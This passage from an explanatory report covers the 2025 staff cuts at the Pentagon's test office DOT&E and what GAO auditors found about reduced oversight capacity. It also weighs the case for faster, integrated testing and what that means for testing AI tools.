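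The finding has had little visible effect. The armed services went on fielding components with insufficient testing, and DOT&E repeated recommendations from its 2023 and 2024 reports. There was some progress late in the fiscal year, when DOT&E approved a test strategy, and Cyber Command also appointed a lead test organisation. An owner who wants a gap in the evidence to affect how a tool is used has to decide the consequence beforehand. For example, the grid company could bar operators from using the tool in the hospitals' district until it has been tested under attack there.

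### The Pentagon's test office since 2025

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut its staff. The memo estimated savings of $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office for Congress, and Military Times (2026) give the main figures:

| | Before the cuts | Just after | Latest figure |
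|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 (January 2026) |
| Posts in the Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 (January 2026) |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | – | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

From 2021 to 2024, the number of programmes ranged from 237 to 266. But POGO reports a fall from 251 to 152, possibly because it compared lists from different dates.

The list shrank by about a third, but the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. This is a rough measure of workload. It leaves out military staff and contractors, some posts are administrative, and only 106 of the original 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

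The GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and reductions in secure workspace made classified work harder. The auditors warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

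That is a warning about risk, but the audit did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault. Much of the evidence came from the remaining staff, who had reason to want more colleagues. The fall in the number of programmes does not mean that 92 systems escaped testing, because some had finished their tests and others had merged or ended. DOT&E did drop some because it judged that oversight was no longer necessary.

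The effect on tests of AI tools is mixed. The Cyber Assessment Program recovered nearly all its posts. But DOT&E lost expertise in electronic warfare, one of the main ways to attack a drone's sensors, and closed its directorate for policy and emerging technologies. It plans to overhaul its manuals with other Pentagon offices, which may be harder with fewer specialists.

#### The case for faster testing

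The department argues that slow testing also does harm, because troops have to wait for better equipment. Hegseth said the aim was to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". DOT&E wants to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests. It would use data from all of them, and from early use in the field, to find faults while they are still cheap to fix.

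This approach had support before the cuts. In August 2024, the Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called for continuous testing that extends into training and operations. In December 2025, the GAO also recommended testing iteratively, involving testers earlier and getting continuing input from users. The department agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five, but Senator Warren's office wrote in August 2026 that the department had acted on none.

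Faster, integrated testing suits AI particularly well. A test that takes a year to arrange may examine a model that is no longer in use, whereas data from daily use can show when performance starts to drift. But contractors, who want their products to pass, produce some of the combined data. DOT&E would therefore need enough specialists to check how contractors collected the data, and a set of test cases that the developers have never seen. Both are harder to provide with fewer staff, even if tests run faster.
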